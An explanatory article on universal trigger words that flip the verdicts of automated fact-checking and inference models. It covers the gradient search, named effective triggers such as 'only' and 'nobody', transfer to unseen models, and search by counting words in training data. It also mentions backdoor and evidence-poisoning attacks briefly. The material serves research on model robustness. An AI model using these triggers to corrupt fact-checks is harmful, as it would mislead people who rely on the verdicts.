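# Trigger Words in Automated Fact-Checking: How They Mislead Models and Which Defences Work

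## What does a fact-checking model do, and what is a trigger word?

Automated fact-checking software reads a claim and related evidence, then gives a verdict on whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or leaves it open. A trigger word is a single word that an attacker can add to many different claims to push the verdict towards the one they want. Trigger words are a concern for anyone who relies on the verdicts. They also suggest that the software may not really be comparing claim and evidence, since a word that adds nothing to the claim should rarely change the result.

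### From claim to verdict

Checking one claim by hand can take a professional fact-checker hours or days, according to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021). The survey divides automated fact-checking into three stages. Claim detection picks out statements worth checking, such as a figure for last month's COVID-19 cases, and leaves out statements like "water is wet". Evidence retrieval searches a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, for text relevant to the claim. Claim verification uses that evidence to reach a verdict on the claim, sometimes with a written justification.

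Practitioners divide the process differently. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact treats monitoring broadcasts and newspapers as a separate step, according to *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims* (Thorne, 2022). The organisers of CheckThat!, a recurring competition for fact-checking systems, include a search for earlier fact-checks of the same claim, and in 2026 they added a final step in which the system writes a whole article for the public (*DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, 2026).

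Trigger words affect the verdict, which comes from a part of the system called the verifier. In 2020 the verifier was typically a mid-sized neural network trained on labelled examples. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) write in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* that a pipeline now usually ends in a large language model that reads a set of passages. Their test data, which are real-world claims from fact-checking organisations, allow a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence.

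A verifier judges how the evidence it is given bears on a claim. Guo and colleagues prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false", because in many cases the system never assesses the evidence itself. Thorne says outright that the aim is not to build a "truth-teller machine". A verifier that follows wrong evidence is therefore still working correctly. It makes an error only when it misjudges what the evidence implies for the claim, and a trigger word is meant to cause this kind of error.

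### FEVER and its three labels

Most research on trigger words in fact-checking uses one dataset, FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). To build it, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (*FEVER*, 2018) had annotators write short claims, each about a single fact, from random sentences in the opening sections of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. The annotators then altered these claims by paraphrasing them, negating them, making them more general or more specific, or replacing a person, thing or relation with a similar or dissimilar one. The resulting 185,445 claims have an average length of 9.4 tokens (words or punctuation marks), so one extra word is about a tenth of a typical claim.

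In a separate step, annotators who had not seen the source sentence labelled each claim SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFO. For the first two labels, they also recorded the Wikipedia sentences that justified their choice, known as the gold evidence. One claim, for example, is that Philip D'Antoni directed the film *Bullitt*. The gold evidence is a sentence that lists Peter Yates as the director and D'Antoni as the producer, so the label is REFUTES.

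In their guidelines, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to be cautious. For example, they wanted the claim "Shakira is Canadian" labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO when the evidence was a sentence calling her a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships, though many readers would call the claim refuted. Even with such rules, annotators did not always agree. When five of them labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels are still fairly accurate. The dataset's makers rechecked 227 examples and found only four with the wrong label, though in others the evidence was insufficient.

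Work on triggers often discusses two features of the data. The first is that the training set is imbalanced, with 80,035 supported claims, 29,775 refuted and 35,639 undecided, while the development and test sets have equal numbers of each. The second is that the wording of the claims hints at the label, because people wrote them specifically for the dataset.

### Why a verdict is a kind of inference

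Natural language inference (NLI) is almost the same task as the one in FEVER, and researchers were working on it long before FEVER existed. A model reads two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral towards it. The correct answer depends on an ordinary reader's judgement rather than strict logic. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the task to their paid workers with a photo caption about two dogs running through a field. Given that caption, it is definitely true that there are animals outdoors (entailment), it might be true that some puppies are running to catch a stick (neutral), and it is definitely false that the pets are sitting on a couch (contradiction).

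The evidence in fact-checking corresponds to the premise in natural language inference (NLI), and the claim corresponds to the hypothesis. Entailment then becomes SUPPORTS, contradiction becomes REFUTES, and neutral becomes NOT ENOUGH INFO. The same model designs serve both tasks because each takes two texts and assigns one of three labels. The main difference is that a fact-checking system has to find its evidence first, whereas an NLI model is given the premise.

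Fact-checking differs slightly from NLI. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues avoided this problem by having both sentences describe one scene. FEVER has no such scene, which is why the Shakira example causes trouble. But the tasks are similar enough that a weakness in NLI models is a good reason to look for the same weakness in verifiers, and this is how researchers came to study trigger words in fact-checking.

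### Trigger words and universal attacks

The term comes from *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019). Its triggers are short strings of words, word pieces or characters that push a model towards a specific output when added to any input from a dataset. Wallace, Feng and colleagues found such strings for NLI models and for models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, answer questions or continue a text. In *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims*, Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein (2020) applied the idea to verifiers trained on FEVER. They used only single words, placed in front of the claim, because longer triggers are harder to fit into a well-formed sentence.

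An attack is universal if it makes the same change to every input. A verifier *f* gives a verdict *f*(*c*, *E*) on claim *c* with evidence *E*. To attack a single claim, an attacker needs a word *w* for which *f*(*w* + *c*, *E*) is the verdict they want. To find a universal trigger, the attacker looks for the one word that minimises the average loss for the wanted verdict over a collection of claims. These are usually all the claims with a given label, such as every SUPPORTS claim when the attacker wants the verdict REFUTES. The loss falls as the model gives the wanted verdict a higher probability. Because the word is chosen for its average effect, a universal trigger may still fail on many claims.

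Unlike a trigger word, a change tailored to one claim has to be found again for the next. An attacker might try different synonyms or misspell names until the verdict changes. Tailored changes can also interfere with evidence retrieval. For example, replacing "Harvard University" with "university" makes the right evidence harder to find, one of many such edits listed by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025) in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*. In a live system a trigger word might disrupt retrieval too, since the claim serves as the search query. The experiments of Atanasova and colleagues exclude this effect by design, so any changed verdict comes from the verifier. Their verifier received gold evidence for SUPPORTS and REFUTES claims. For NOT ENOUGH INFO claims, which have no gold evidence, it received sentences picked by a retrieval system, as Hugging Face's *Dataset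 Card for fever_gold_evidence* confirms.

Trigger words are easy to confuse with backdoors, partly because research on backdoors also uses the term "triggers". In a backdoor attack, an attacker plants a pattern in the training data, perhaps an odd word that always appears with one label, and later puts the same pattern into an input to cause the wrong answer. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US standards institute NIST, that this usually requires control of both the training data and the later inputs. A trigger word in the sense used here requires control of the input only, because the verifier learned its response to the word from ordinary training data. Removing malicious training examples would therefore not help.

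An attacker can also tamper with the sources instead of the claim. In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) added machine-written documents to the collection that a fact-checking system searches, or altered documents already there, and performance dropped significantly. Abdelnabi and Fritz give a taxonomy of such attacks in *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022). A verifier that relies on a forged article may be interpreting it correctly, so the remedy is to choose better sources, whereas a trigger word causes the verifier to misinterpret sound evidence.

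### What the attacker has to know

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture, its parameters and, in the strict definition of Vassilev and colleagues, its training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the output, which may be a probability for each verdict or only the verdict. Many real cases fall between the two.

The usual search for trigger words is white-box, meaning it uses the model's internal gradients to choose which word to try next. Keeping a model private still gives little protection, because triggers found on one model can work on another. Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on two NLI models, and the words also worked on a third model that was not used in the search. An attacker can therefore find triggers on their own model, trained on similar data, and use them against the real target. Anyone who has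 the trigger word can then use it without skill or access to the model.

### When a changed verdict is an error

In an invented example, the claim is "The bridge opened in 1932" and the evidence sentence is "The bridge opened to traffic in March 1932." The correct verdict is SUPPORTS.

"Reportedly, the bridge opened in 1932" is more guarded than the original, but the evidence still supports it, at least on an ordinary reading. The edit is label-preserving, meaning that the correct verdict stays the same. If the verifier now answers REFUTES, the added word has caused an error.

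The evidence contradicts the edited claim "The bridge never opened in 1932", so the correct verdict is now REFUTES and the edit is label-flipping. A verifier that switches from SUPPORTS to REFUTES is right, but an experimenter who still grades against the old label will count this correct answer as a successful attack. This risk is real, since Atanasova and colleagues found that "none" is a common trigger for turning SUPPORTS into REFUTES.

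Words other than negations can also change the label. The evidence doesn't mention secrecy, so under FEVER's cautious guidelines, "The bridge secretly opened in 1932" should probably be labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO. Two careful people could disagree about that label, or about the effect of adding "reportedly". With a three-way label, deciding whether an added word is harmless or makes a new claim is partly a matter of judgement.

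Researchers commonly score verifiers by accuracy and macro F1. Accuracy is the share of claims that get the correct verdict. Macro F1 is the average of three scores, one for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Each label's score combines precision and recall. For REFUTES, precision is the share of the verifier's REFUTES verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of the claims that are actually REFUTES that the verifier labels as such. A perfect macro F1 is 1.

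### Who would use a trigger word

The most obvious use of a trigger word is to get a falsehood accepted as true. Wallace and colleagues imagine someone adding a sentence to a fake news article so that a classifier labels the article legitimate. Someone could also use a trigger to get a true but inconvenient claim marked as refuted. Liu and colleagues think the stakes are rising. They cite Meta's decision to end its partnerships with professional fact-checkers in favour of notes written by users, which they believe leaves more of the work to automated systems.

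It is less clear whether real attackers would bother. The real-world cases that Vassilev and colleagues discuss come from face recognition, phishing-page detection and malware filters, not fact-checking. In the phishing case, the attackers succeeded by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using optimisation. Someone trying to fool a fact-checking system might likewise just reword the claim a few times and see what gets through.

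Trigger words are also useful as a diagnostic, even if no attacker ever uses them. If the same word changes the verdict on thousands of claims about unrelated subjects, each with different evidence, the model must have learned something general about that word. An edit tailored to a single claim is less informative, because it may fool the verifier only through a quirk of that claim.

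## How are trigger words found, and how far does accuracy fall?

The simplest way to find a trigger word is to put each word in the vocabulary in front of every claim and see which one changes the most verdicts. With 50,000 words and 1,000 claims, that takes 50 million runs of the model. To avoid most of these runs, Wallace and colleagues run the model on a batch of examples, estimate from that run how every other word would change the verdicts, and test only the few dozen words that look best. A single word found this way cut the accuracy of natural language inference models on entailment examples to nearly zero. On a verifier trained on FEVER, one word did the same for supported claims, but accuracy fell much less on refuted and undecided claims.

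### What the search minimises

Suppose the attacker wants supported claims to come out as REFUTES. With the trigger *t* in front of claim *c*ᵢ, the verifier gives REFUTES some probability *p*ᵢ. The loss for that claim is −ln *p*ᵢ, which is about 3.9 when the probability is 0.02, about 0.7 when it is 0.5, and close to zero when the verifier is nearly certain. The search looks for the word with the smallest average loss over all *N* claims:

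minimise over *t*: (1/*N*) × Σ −ln *p*ᵢ(REFUTES | *t* + *c*ᵢ, *E*ᵢ)

The evidence *E*ᵢ stays the same throughout, and only the word *t* varies.

The attacker wants to change as many verdicts as possible, but uses average loss as a stand-in because the shortcut needs a quantity that varies smoothly, and a count of verdicts changes in jumps. The word with the lowest loss may therefore not be the one that changes the most verdicts. For example, raising the probability of REFUTES from 0.02 to 0.10 on one claim cuts the loss by 1.6 but leaves the verdict unchanged, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 on another cuts the loss by only 0.2 but changes the verdict.

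### How one gradient scores the whole vocabulary

A neural network stores each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. During training, software computes how a small change in each model parameter would affect the loss. It can do the same for each number in the trigger's embedding. The resulting gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so moving the embedding the opposite way lowers the loss.

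An attacker working on images could take a small step in that direction, because a pixel can become slightly darker. This is harder with words, because a point close to the embedding of "the" is probably not the embedding of any word. The attacker has to jump to the embedding of another word, such as "nobody".

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to find single-character changes that mislead a model without testing every possible change. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto's centenary made a four-topic news classifier switch its label from World to Science and Technology, with 95% confidence. The method multiplies the step from the old character to the new one by the gradient of the loss. This gives a first-order estimate of how much the swap would change the loss, assuming the loss keeps changing at its current rate over the whole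 step. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to estimate the effect of every possible swap.

HotFlip picks the swap that most *raises* the loss on the correct label. Wallace and colleagues wanted a particular wrong label, so they pick the swap that most *lowers* the loss on that label. If *e*(*w*) is the embedding of a candidate word, *e*(*t*) the embedding of the current trigger and *g* the gradient, the score is a dot product:

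score(*w*) = (*e*(*w*) − *e*(*t*)) · *g*

The search picks the word with the lowest score. In an invented example with two-dimensional embeddings, the current trigger is at (0, 0) and the gradient is (0.8, −0.5), so the loss rises with the first coordinate and falls with the second.

- A candidate at (−1, 1) scores (−1 × 0.8) + (1 × −0.5) = −1.3.
- A candidate at (0.2, 0.1) scores (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.1 × −0.5) = 0.11.

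The first word is estimated to cut the loss by 1.3 and the second to raise it slightly, so the search chooses the first. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions, and a computer can do it for a whole vocabulary in less time than one run of the model.

The gradient in the formula is an average over a batch of examples. Suppose the (0.8, −0.5) above came from two claims, one with gradient (1.0, −0.2) and the other with (0.6, −0.8). The word at (−1, 1) scores −1.2 on the first claim and −1.4 on the second, which average to −1.3, the same score the averaged gradient gives. Scoring words against the averaged gradient therefore gives the same result as scoring them on each claim and averaging afterwards, with a fraction of the computation. However, the average doesn't show how much a word's effect varies between claims. A word can have a good average because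 it strongly affects some claims, even if it has no effect, or the opposite effect, on others.

### Testing the candidates and repeating

The estimate is crude because the slope at "the" is a poor guide to what happens far from it, where most words are. It also gives larger scores to longer steps in the same direction. A word at (−2, 2) would score −2.6, twice as good as the word at (−1, 1), although the straight-line assumption is less safe over the longer distance.

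Wallace and colleagues therefore used the scores only to make a shortlist. For the inference models, they took the 40 best-scoring words, put each one in front of the examples in the current batch, and measured the actual loss. The word with the lowest loss became the new trigger. They then computed the gradient at that word on another batch and repeated the process until the trigger stopped changing.

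The search began with "the" as the initial trigger, but starting from the word nearest the centre of all the embeddings worked about as well. Restarting from several random points led to different words with similar losses, which means that a model has many effective triggers and that the one a search finds depends partly on where it starts.

They also tried a more literal version of the image attack, which moves the embedding a small step against the gradient and then replaces it with that of the nearest real word. They dropped this version because it found triggers more slowly. For triggers of several words, the full method works through the positions from left to right and can keep a few promising sequences at each step (beam search). A one-word trigger has only one position, and on classification tasks they saw little or no gain from keeping more than one sequence.

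The procedure does not check whether the new word fits the sentence or preserves its meaning. When Ebrahimi and colleagues had earlier moved from swapping letters to swapping whole words, they allowed a swap only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they excluded function words. Under those rules they fooled a film-review classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly. They attacked one sentence at a time by replacing words, so the figure does not carry over to triggers, but it suggests that much of a word-level attack's power comes from the freedom to change the meaning.

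### "Nobody" and the inference models

Wallace and colleagues tried the search on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs that Bowman and colleagues built from photo captions. They placed one word in front of the hypothesis, which corresponds to the claim in fact-checking. To find words that would work on more than one model, they averaged the gradients of ESIM, which processes each sentence in order, and DA (Decomposable Attention), which matches words between the two sentences. They left a third model, DA-ELMo, out of the search. They searched for triggers on the development set and measured accuracy on the test set, so the triggers were tested on new examples.

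The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adding the most damaging word for each correct label. Damage is measured on DA-ELMo for neutral and contradiction examples, and on the two searched models for entailment examples.

| Correct label | Trigger | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.5 → 0.03 | 89.5 → 0.15 | 90.9 → 0.50 |
| Neutral | nobody | 84.6 → 0.53 | 79.7 → 8.5 | 83.0 → 13.6 |
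| Contradiction | joyously | 86.3 → 73.3 | 84.8 → 70.9 | 85.2 → 60.7 |

The wrong answers were also the ones the attackers wanted. With "nobody" in front, the DA model labelled 99.43% of entailment examples as contradictions, compared with 1.96% without it. With "never", it labelled 95.9% as contradictions. Other words made it label the same examples as neutral, including 94.2% of them with "sad" and 98.4% with "championship". A model that gives the same answer for nearly all of these examples when "championship" is added is probably not comparing the two sentences. The result for "nobody" is weaker evidence of this, because adding that word can make a true statement false.

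Contradiction examples held up far better, and the errors that the triggers did add were almost entirely contradictions labelled as neutral. Before the attack, the DA model labelled 5.1% of these examples as entailment. Adding any of the five strongest triggers to the front lowered that share to between 0.03% and 2.9% and roughly tripled the share labelled neutral. The triggers therefore reduced the error equivalent to passing a refuted claim as supported in fact-checking.

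A single word was enough to do all this, but some tasks take more. On film reviews, where Wallace and colleagues barred obvious sentiment words from the triggers, accuracy on positive reviews was 46% with one trigger word and 13% with ten.

The words transferred well to DA-ELMo, the model held out of the search. Wallace and colleagues remark that its accuracy fell the most. Their averages over five triggers are consistent with this for entailment and contradiction, but on neutral examples ESIM's accuracy fell by 81 points and DA-ELMo's by 64. The test was also fairly easy, because DA-ELMo has the same design as one of the two models used in the search, apart from the embeddings, and all three were trained on the same data. The paper leaves transfer to a model trained on different data for later work.

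### An attacker can do without the gradient

A more recent rerun of the search suggests that gradient guidance matters less than it seems, at least for natural language inference. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the gradient-guided method on SNLI with several methods that need less computation. The least computationally demanding one draws words at random from the vocabulary, tries them on the data and keeps the one with the best loss.

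On entailment examples, where the attack tried to make the model predict contradiction, accuracy was 0.910 before any trigger was added. The gradient search found "mars", which reduced it to 0.001, and random sampling found "sisters", which reduced it to 0.006. Stepping along the gradient to the nearest word, which Wallace and colleagues had set aside as slow, found "nobody" again and reduced accuracy to 0.0006. Even a word picked by hand, "Except", reduced it to 0.051. These differences don't matter to an attacker, because each word makes the model wrong on about 95% of the examples or more.

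The methods also gave similar results on contradiction examples, where neither lowered accuracy very much. Accuracy began at 0.795, and the best word for pushing these examples towards entailment reduced it to 0.661 with the gradient and 0.667 with random sampling. The resistance therefore comes from the models or the data, and a smarter search would probably not overcome it.

Random sampling needs only the model's outputs. The attacker can compute the loss from the probabilities or, if the system reveals only its verdicts, count how many change. Keeping the model's parameters secret therefore protects it even less than the transfer results suggest, though an operator could still notice someone sending many near-identical queries, or limit them.

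The same experiments show that a fall in accuracy doesn't prove a trigger worked as intended, because accuracy doesn't measure which wrong label the model chose. When the gradient search looked for a word to push neutral examples towards entailment, it again found "mars", and accuracy fell from 0.881 to 0.014. But "mars" had also made the model label entailment examples as contradictions, so it very likely did the same to the neutral ones, which would not help an attacker who wanted entailment. Some words chosen for one direction even help the model. Arockiaraj and colleagues picked "because" by hand to make neutral examples look like entailments, but adding it in front raised accuracy on those examples to 0.957.

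### The same search on a FEVER verifier

Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein applied the method to fact-checking in 2020. As their verifier, they used RoBERTa, a language model Facebook had released the year before, and trained it further on FEVER to choose between the three verdicts. The model received gold evidence for supported and refuted claims, and the attack added one word before the claim. They then developed a version of the search that is also meant to preserve the claim's meaning, but the results here come from the plain version, which looks only for a changed verdict.

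The search was run separately for each of the six ways to change one verdict into another. The results are F1 scores, averaged over the ten best triggers for each change.

| Correct verdict | Wanted verdict | F1 without trigger | F1 with trigger | Example triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS | REFUTES | 0.938 | 0.060 | only, nothing |
| SUPPORTS | NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0.938 | 0.611 | neither, none |
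| REFUTES | SUPPORTS | 0.846 | 0.749 | some, Sometimes |
| REFUTES | NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0.846 | 0.715 | recommended |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | REFUTES | 0.817 | 0.685 | Only, nobody |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO | SUPPORTS | 0.817 | 0.793 | existed |

Overall, macro F1 fell from 0.866 to 0.602. The second figure is the plain average of the six attacks' scores in the fourth column, and it describes none of them well. One score is so low that the average without it would be 0.71. The result an attacker gets depends on which verdict they are after.

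Attackers can make a true claim look false by adding a single word. "Only" by itself reduced F1 on supported claims to 0.014, so the verifier recognised hardly any of them, even though it had the right evidence. The other nine triggers in that group were nearly as effective.

Triggers for turning supported claims into undecided ones varied much more in strength. The three best, "neither", "none" and "Neither", reduced F1 to 0.047, 0.071 and 0.155. The average across all ten was 0.611, so the other seven must have averaged about 0.83, not far below the score with no trigger. Ten triggers are not always ten different words, because RoBERTa's vocabulary has separate entries for "neither" and "Neither" and the search counts both.

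The attack that most people worry about, making a false claim look true, worked poorly here. Pushing refuted claims towards SUPPORTS lowered F1 by about 0.10 on average, and the most effective single word, "some", brought it to 0.687. Even those losses may overstate the danger because F1, like accuracy, doesn't distinguish between wrong labels. The verifier may have labelled some of the refuted claims NOT ENOUGH INFO rather than SUPPORTS, which is of limited use to someone spreading a falsehood. Pushing NOT ENOUGH INFO claims towards SUPPORTS was even less effective, lowering F1 by only 0.024.

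The inference models showed the same pattern. In both cases, one word can overturn a positive verdict, but hardly any word can produce one. Because the two experiments used different models and different data, their agreement is some evidence that the pattern is not specific to one model or dataset. But both datasets consist of sentences that paid or recruited annotators wrote for the purpose, and the way they wrote explains much of the pattern.

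The ten triggers are the best that the search could find, so the averages show what a determined attacker can achieve. An arbitrary extra word would lower accuracy much less. Several of the strongest triggers, such as "nothing", "none" and "nobody", are negations, which can reverse a claim's meaning, so some of the changed verdicts may be correct.

### Has anyone repeated the result?

The FEVER figures come from one mid-sized verifier from 2020 and don't show how the far larger language models now in use behave. Researchers would have to repeat the experiment on those models to find out.

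As of September 2025, it seems that nobody had tested the 2020 trigger-word attack on a second verifier. Liu and colleagues catalogue 38 ways of attacking a fact-checking system through the claim, most of them tested on FEVER. Only the 2020 attack uses trigger words found by a search, and their summary of results lists no second verifier for it. They also describe attacks that exploit access to the verifier's internals as underexplored. Their table lists the trigger attack as a black-box method, but the search uses the verifier's gradients at every step, so the label fits only the later stage, when someone uses a word that has already been found.

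The closest attack to a trigger word in Liu and colleagues' catalogue comes from FactEval, a 2025 benchmark by Mamta and Cocarascu that applies 17 kinds of edit to FEVER claims. One edit adds the phrase "and true is true" three times to the end of every claim. This is a universal attack in the strict sense because every claim gets the same harmless addition, although a person wrote the phrase rather than finding it through a search. Liu and colleagues list it among the most disruptive edits for both older verifiers and large language models. Fixed additions can therefore still reduce accuracy on FEVER. But adding twelve words is a much larger change than adding one, so this result is weak evidence about whether "only" or "neither" would still work.

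*FactFlip*, an undated code repository from softlab-unimore, is a direct successor to the 2020 attack, but on different data. It looks for universal trigger words in claim verification without using gradients or training data. It starts from a list of antonym pairs and ranks the words by how they shift the verifier's raw output scores. A large language model then works the chosen word into each claim and checks the result, so that the claim still reads as a proper sentence. The code also has a mode that inserts the raw trigger, which is closer to the 2020 attack, and another that uses three words at a time. For comparison, it includes triggers from AutoPrompt, which uses gradients.

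The repository's instructions cover a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which allows a comparison with the 2020 verifier, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a much larger language model. They name two datasets. SciFact contains about 1,400 scientific claims annotated by experts, and FM2 contains claims that people wrote in a game to fool other players. According to Liu and colleagues, FM2 has fewer word pairs that reveal the label, so it would be a good test of whether triggers become less effective when the wording reveals less. The repository includes the generated claims and the commands for measuring the attack's success, but no success rates, and its instructions do not include FEVER.

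## Why can one word decide the verdict?

Some words in FEVER's claims appear with one label far more often than with the others. A verifier learns these pairings because they help it pick the right label during training, and it can then apply them to a claim where they mislead. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) measured how well the wording alone predicts the label. They trained a claim-only model, a classifier based on the language model BERT that never sees the evidence. It picked the right label out of three for 61.7% of FEVER's development claims, compared with 33.3% for always guessing the same label.

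Reading the evidence improves results surprisingly little. NSMN, the leading system in the competition that accompanied FEVER, reached 69.7% with evidence, only eight points more than BERT without it. Decomposable Attention, one of the designs that Wallace and colleagues attacked, reached 52.1% with evidence, which is below BERT's score without it.

### Phrases that give the label away

Schuster and colleagues counted bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words) in the training claims to find out what the claim-only model was relying on. Claims containing "did not" are labelled REFUTES 83% of the time, although only about 20% of all training claims have that label. For "yet to", "refused to", "failed to" and "unable to", the figure is between 87% and 90%. These phrases predict the label at least as well in the development set, where the figure for "did not" is 90%, so a model that relies on them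 scores well there too.

Many of these phrases appeared because annotators negated true sentences to make them false. In *FAVIQ*, Park, Min and colleagues (2021) read 30 randomly chosen refuted claims from FEVER. Nine contained an explicit negation, such as a claim that the film *Southpaw* "hasn't been released yet", and another four replaced a word with its opposite.

Ranking phrases by the share of their uses that have one label doesn't work well, because a phrase that occurs only twice, both times in refuted claims, gets a perfect 100%. Schuster and colleagues therefore ranked them by local mutual information (LMI), which also takes into account how common a phrase is. For a phrase *w* and a label *l*:

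LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × ln( *p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*) )

The logarithm measures how much more often the label occurs with the phrase than it does overall. The factor in front, *p*(*w*, *l*), is the share of all phrase occurrences in the dataset that are this phrase in a claim with this label. In an invented dataset with 10,000 phrase occurrences, 2,000 of them in refuted claims, *p*(REFUTES) is 0.2.

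| Phrase | Occurrences | In refuted claims | *p*(REFUTES given phrase) | LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| did not | 100 | 80 | 0.80 | 0.008 × ln 4 = 0.0111 |
| ate soup | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.0002 × ln 5 = 0.0003 |
| in the | 500 | 100 | 0.20 | 0.01 × ln 1 = 0 |

"Ate soup" predicts the label perfectly, but it occurs so rarely that a model gains almost nothing by learning it. "In the" is common but doesn't help predict the label. "Did not" is both common and informative, and its score is more than thirty times that of "ate soup".

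In FEVER's real training data, "did not" has the highest score for REFUTES, 1,478 millionths. The highest-scoring phrase for SUPPORTS, "united states", has 271, and the highest for NOT ENOUGH INFO, "worked with", has 221. Some of the NOT ENOUGH INFO phrases are people's names, such as "wyatt earp" and "tim rice", which never occur in the development claims and so cannot help a model there. Schuster and colleagues estimate that the 1,000 strongest bigrams could reveal the verdict for 34.3% of REFUTES claims in the development set, 32.8% of SUPPORTS claims and 16.2% of NOT ENOUGH INFO claims. Negation is therefore the most visible part of the problem, but other phrases can also reveal the verdict.

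By a rough calculation, the phrase "did not" multiplies the odds that a training claim is REFUTES by about 19, from about 1 to 4 to about 5 to 1. If a verifier combined the phrase with the evidence ideally, the evidence would have to count against REFUTES by 5 to 1 to bring the odds back to even. The phrase could therefore settle a doubtful case, but clear evidence should easily outweigh it. Frequency alone doesn't explain why "only" overturned nearly every supported claim in the attack by Atanasova and colleagues. Either the verifier must have given the word more weight than the training data justify, or the word must have changed the claims' meaning.

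### Testing whether a verifier uses the shortcut

A high claim-only score shows that the shortcut exists in the dataset, but not that a verifier given the evidence relies on it. Such a verifier might instead learn to compare the claim with the evidence properly. To test this, Schuster and colleagues built the symmetric test set, on which the shortcut doesn't help.

They began with an ordinary FEVER pair. The claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life, and the evidence says he belonged to a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, so the label is REFUTES. They then wrote a second pair by hand, with the same label but the opposite facts. Its claim is that Williams moved from Cuba to California at 15, and its evidence is that he was born in Havana and didn't leave the country until he died. Swapping the evidence between the two claims produces two more pairs, both labelled SUPPORTS.

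| Claim | Evidence: Los Angeles gang | Evidence: never left Cuba |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed in Cuba his whole life | REFUTES | SUPPORTS |
| Moved to California at 15 | SUPPORTS | REFUTES |

Each claim now appears once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. Any phrase in a claim therefore appears with SUPPORTS exactly half the time, so a model that sees only the claim can do no better than chance. The set also includes supported claims that contain negations. For example, the claim that Aristotle did not visit Athens is paired with invented evidence that he never went there.

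This procedure expanded 99 supported and 140 refuted pairs to a total of 956. Schuster and colleagues left out the NOT ENOUGH INFO label, so accuracy on this set is not comparable with the three-label figures above. BERT with evidence scored 86.2% on the supported and refuted claims in FEVER's development set but only 58.3% on the generated pairs, where guessing would give 50%. NSMN fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, and ESIM, the other design that Wallace and colleagues attacked, fell from 80.8% to 55.9%.

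Bad labels can't explain a fall of that size, because two people relabelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the intended labels 94% of the time. Some labels are still debatable. For example, a strict FEVER annotator might choose NOT ENOUGH INFO because belonging to a Los Angeles gang doesn't establish that Williams moved there at 15.

The test may be harsher than it looks, though. Schuster and colleagues started from pairs that NSMN had labelled correctly, which probably include more than their share of claims with phrases that hint at the right label. Those phrases then mislead the verifier in the swapped pairs. The invented evidence also contradicts real facts, and BERT's original training included Wikipedia, so some of its errors could come from what it had already learned about Aristotle or Tim Roth. But ESIM, which had much less background knowledge, fell by nearly as much.

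*Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2020) later reported a smaller drop. Thorne and Vlachos trained their own verifiers on FEVER and tested them on a later release of the symmetric data, which had 1,420 pairs split into a development and a test part. BERT scored 74.8% on the test part. RoBERTa, the kind of model that Atanasova and colleagues attacked, scored 78.3%, compared with 88.1% on ordinary FEVER claims, so it was using the shortcut but also comparing claims with evidence to some extent. Both scores are higher than the earlier 58.3%, probably in part because that figure leaves out the original FEVER pairs, which are the easy quarter of the set. Adding them back would raise it to at most 69%, so differences in training or in the pairs must account for the rest.

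### Trigger words are often give-away words

If verifiers rely on such words, a search for triggers should find the same words. Wallace and colleagues checked this for natural language inference by ranking every word in SNLI's hypotheses by its pointwise mutual information with each label, which is the LMI formula without the factor in front of the logarithm. They added 100 to every count to keep rare words from dominating. They then checked where each trigger ranked for the label it was meant to produce.

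"Nobody" ranked first of all words for contradiction. All ten triggers listed for that label were above the 97th percentile, including words with no negative meaning, such as "cats" and "sleeping". Eight of the ten triggers for neutral were above the 95th percentile, but only five of the ten for entailment were, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd. The match is therefore closer for contradiction and neutral, which triggers can produce, than for entailment, which they can hardly produce at all.

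The match between the two rankings could be a coincidence, so Wallace and colleagues also tested words taken straight from the top of the list for contradiction, without running the search. Adding "no" to the front of the hypothesis cut the Decomposable Attention model's accuracy on entailment examples from 89.5% to 2.3%. "Naked" lowered it to 3.8% and "tv" to 1.5%. The word "tv" doesn't negate a sentence, but workers who needed a false description of an outdoor photo presumably often wrote that the people in it were watching television. An attacker who has the training data can therefore find effective triggers by counting words, without access to the model.

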